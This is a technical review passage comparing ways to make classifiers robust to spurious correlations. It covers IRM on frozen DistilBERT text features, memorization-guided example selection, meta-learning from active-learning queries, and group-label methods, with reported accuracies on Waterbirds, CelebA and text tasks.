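An invariance penalty can reject a spurious feature that predicts better than the core feature. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* tested IRMv1 on frozen DistilBERT features, with a linear classifier as the only trainable part. The tasks were to judge whether a book review is helpful, to assign a news article to one of four topics, and to tell thrillers from romances by their descriptions. The study created misleading shortcuts in three ways:

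- For a label-generated shortcut, it inserted a neutral word such as "moon" or "sun" before common words like "the" and "of". The inserted word matched the label in 70% of the texts in one training environment, 90% in the other, and none at test. It also flipped 20% of the training labels.
- For confounding, a hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted word. The word failed to match the hidden variable 1% of the time in one environment, 10% in the other, and always at test.
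- For selection bias, it left the texts alone but chose them so that an existing property, such as length or star rating, agreed with the label in 70% or 90% of the training texts and none of the test texts.

The table gives test accuracy with the shortcut reversed, for ERM and then IRM.

| Shortcut | Book reviews | News | Films |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label-generated | 11.7%, 67.2% | 41.7%, 79.8% | 14.7%, 72.8% |
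| Confounding | 50.1%, 63.8% | 24.4%, 69.9% | 62.2%, 69.1% |
| Selection bias | 54.4%, 72.1% | 75.6%, 83.6% | 20.9%, 70.1% |

IRM was more accurate than ERM on the test data in all nine cases, but 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate on validation texts that resembled the training data. IRM's test accuracy tended to rise as the difference between the two environments grew.

These are among the best results for IRM outside Colored MNIST, but the conditions favoured IRM. The classifier had 768 features and at least 70,000 training texts, so it could not interpolate the training data and the penalty still affected training. The study also chose the penalty weight by accuracy on data with the shortcut reversed, as is usual for Colored MNIST, although the exact weight usually made only a modest difference within the range tried.

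The search for that weight gave results less favourable to IRM under confounding. It covered four levels of label noise on each dataset, and ERM beat every version of IRM in all twelve combinations of dataset and noise level. ERM scored 78% to 88% on news articles in the search but 24% in the main results, so the shortcut must have been much weaker in the search. When the shortcut was generated from the label and no labels were flipped, ERM scored 80.7% on news, while IRM with the chosen weight scored 73.3%. IRM's advantage therefore depended on a shortcut strong enough to lower ERM's score substantially.

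Two further tests used less artificial shortcuts. In one, a classifier distinguished two professions using short biographies. The person's gender was the one typical of their profession in 99% of biographies in one training environment and 80% in the other. When this association was reversed at test, mean accuracy over ten pairs of professions was 43% for ERM and 79% for IRM. Each environment had at least 1,000 biographies, so these datasets may have been much smaller than the others. On average, IRM's gains were largest for similar professions, such as physician and nurse, whose biographies are hard to separate by content.

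IRM did less well with names that already had associations from the language model's pretraining. The study inserted Morgan Freeman's name into positive film reviews and Adam Sandler's into negative ones, in 5% of reviews. With a penalty weight of 10, IRM was about as accurate as ERM over all the test conditions (74.5% against 73.9%) and somewhat less sensitive to the names. At a weight of 100, its overall accuracy fell to 70.4%, but misleading names reduced its accuracy by only 5 points on average, compared with 19 for ERM. This average combines an undercorrection for Freeman, whose name still reduced accuracy by 15 points in negative reviews, with an overcorrection for Sandler, whose name increased accuracy by 5 points in positive ones.

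There is less evidence on language models whose weights are all trainable. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* cites a 2021 study by Dranker, He and Belinkov, which found little benefit from IRM when the environments were natural genres of text. IRM worked better when they built the environments to differ in a known bias. Peyrard and colleagues (2022) obtained clearer benefits from an invariant language-modelling objective in controlled experiments than on broad collections of text. The 2026 study leaves full fine-tuning to future work and warns that extra capacity could let a model satisfy the penalty without becoming robust, a failure that both Wald and colleagues and Lin observed in other models.

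### Finding unusual examples without environment labels

Even if nobody recorded where the examples came from, a method can still look for those that contradict the spurious feature. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) rely on networks' frequent tendency to learn simple spurious features first. They exaggerate this tendency in one network by giving more weight to the examples with the lowest loss after each pass through the data. They then freeze that network and train a second one on what the first leaves unexplained.

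The second network's output is added to the logarithm of the first network's probabilities. Suppose the first network relies on backgrounds and gives a waterbird on land only a 5% chance of being a waterbird. The second network then has to make up 2.9 in log-odds, and the background can't help it do that. For a waterbird on water, the first network already favours the correct class by 2.9 in log-odds, so the second has little left to learn.

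Each network's loss on an example, summed over training, measures how hard the spurious or the core part of that example is. Fazla and Hashemi use the two scores to choose a small set of examples with and without the spurious correlation, then train an ordinary ERM model on it. On Waterbirds, training on a chosen 10% of the training data, about 480 pictures, improved ERM's worst-group accuracy by 11.3%. Computing the scores still requires the whole training set, so the result doesn't show that 480 pictures would be enough if no others were available.

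Active learning instead asks a person to label new examples that the current model is unsure about, often ones on which the core and spurious features disagree. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that adding these examples to the training set wastes much of their value. If 50 new pictures are added to the 4,795 in Waterbirds, they make up 1% of the average loss, and a large network can memorise them.

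Their method keeps the new examples separate. In its simplest form, with $L_o$ the loss on the old data, $L_q$ the loss on the new examples and $\eta$ a step size, it minimises

$$L_o(\theta) + L_q\big(\theta - \eta\,\nabla L_o(\theta)\big)$$

The last term measures how well the model does on the new examples after one more training step on the old ones. It favours weights from which ordinary training leads towards features that also work on the new examples. Chew and Wang report gains in minority-group accuracy of up to 29.9% on Waterbirds. However, the objective does not rule out memorisation, because the gradient and both terms are zero if the model fits both the old and the new examples exactly.

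### What each option requires

Most of these methods remove the need for one kind of missing information but require another. The table lists what each method needs besides inputs and their labels.

| Method | Additional requirement |
| --- | --- |
| ERM, with or without whitening | None |
| IRM and similar penalties | The environment of each training example |
| Group DRO and reweighting | The group of each training example |
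| DFR | A held-out set with group labels and enough examples of every group |
| AFR | A held-out set, with group labels on part of it to choose settings |
| Fazla and Hashemi's selection | None, but a training set large enough to contain unusual examples |
| Chew and Wang's active learning | Unlabelled examples and someone to label them |

Tuning a method's settings can require information that training does not. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that earlier methods for training sets without group labels were still tuned on a validation set with many minority examples. Tuning IRM's penalty weight raises a similar problem. Whitening adds no setting of its own, and Holstege and colleagues chose the ridge strength using class labels alone.

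Group labels for the whole training set are expensive but can help a lot. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses them to compute the average representation of each group. The method discourages the classifier from using directions that separate groups with the same label, and encourages it to use directions that separate the labels. The table compares worst-group accuracies from the paper, some of which come from earlier work.

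| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 69.1% | 62.6% |
| Group DRO | 78.6% | 89.0% |
| Park and colleagues' method | 91.2% | 91.4% |

DFR needs far fewer group labels, but finding the rare examples still takes work. In Holstege and colleagues' Waterbirds validation set, only 13 of 1,199 pictures show a waterbird on land. Someone with labels for the type of bird but not the background would have to check all 254 waterbirds to find those 13, and about 260 landbirds to find 13 on water. A balanced sample of 52 would therefore require checking roughly 515 pictures.

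Environment labels often require no extra annotation, because there is usually a record of which hospital or camera an image came from. But a few hundred examples may be too few to show that a correlation differs between those sources. If the network is pretrained and a particular spurious feature is suspected, checking a few hundred examples for that feature is therefore likely to be a better use of effort than tuning an invariance penalty. If nobody can name the feature, environment labels have an advantage, because they can reveal a correlation nobody thought to check.
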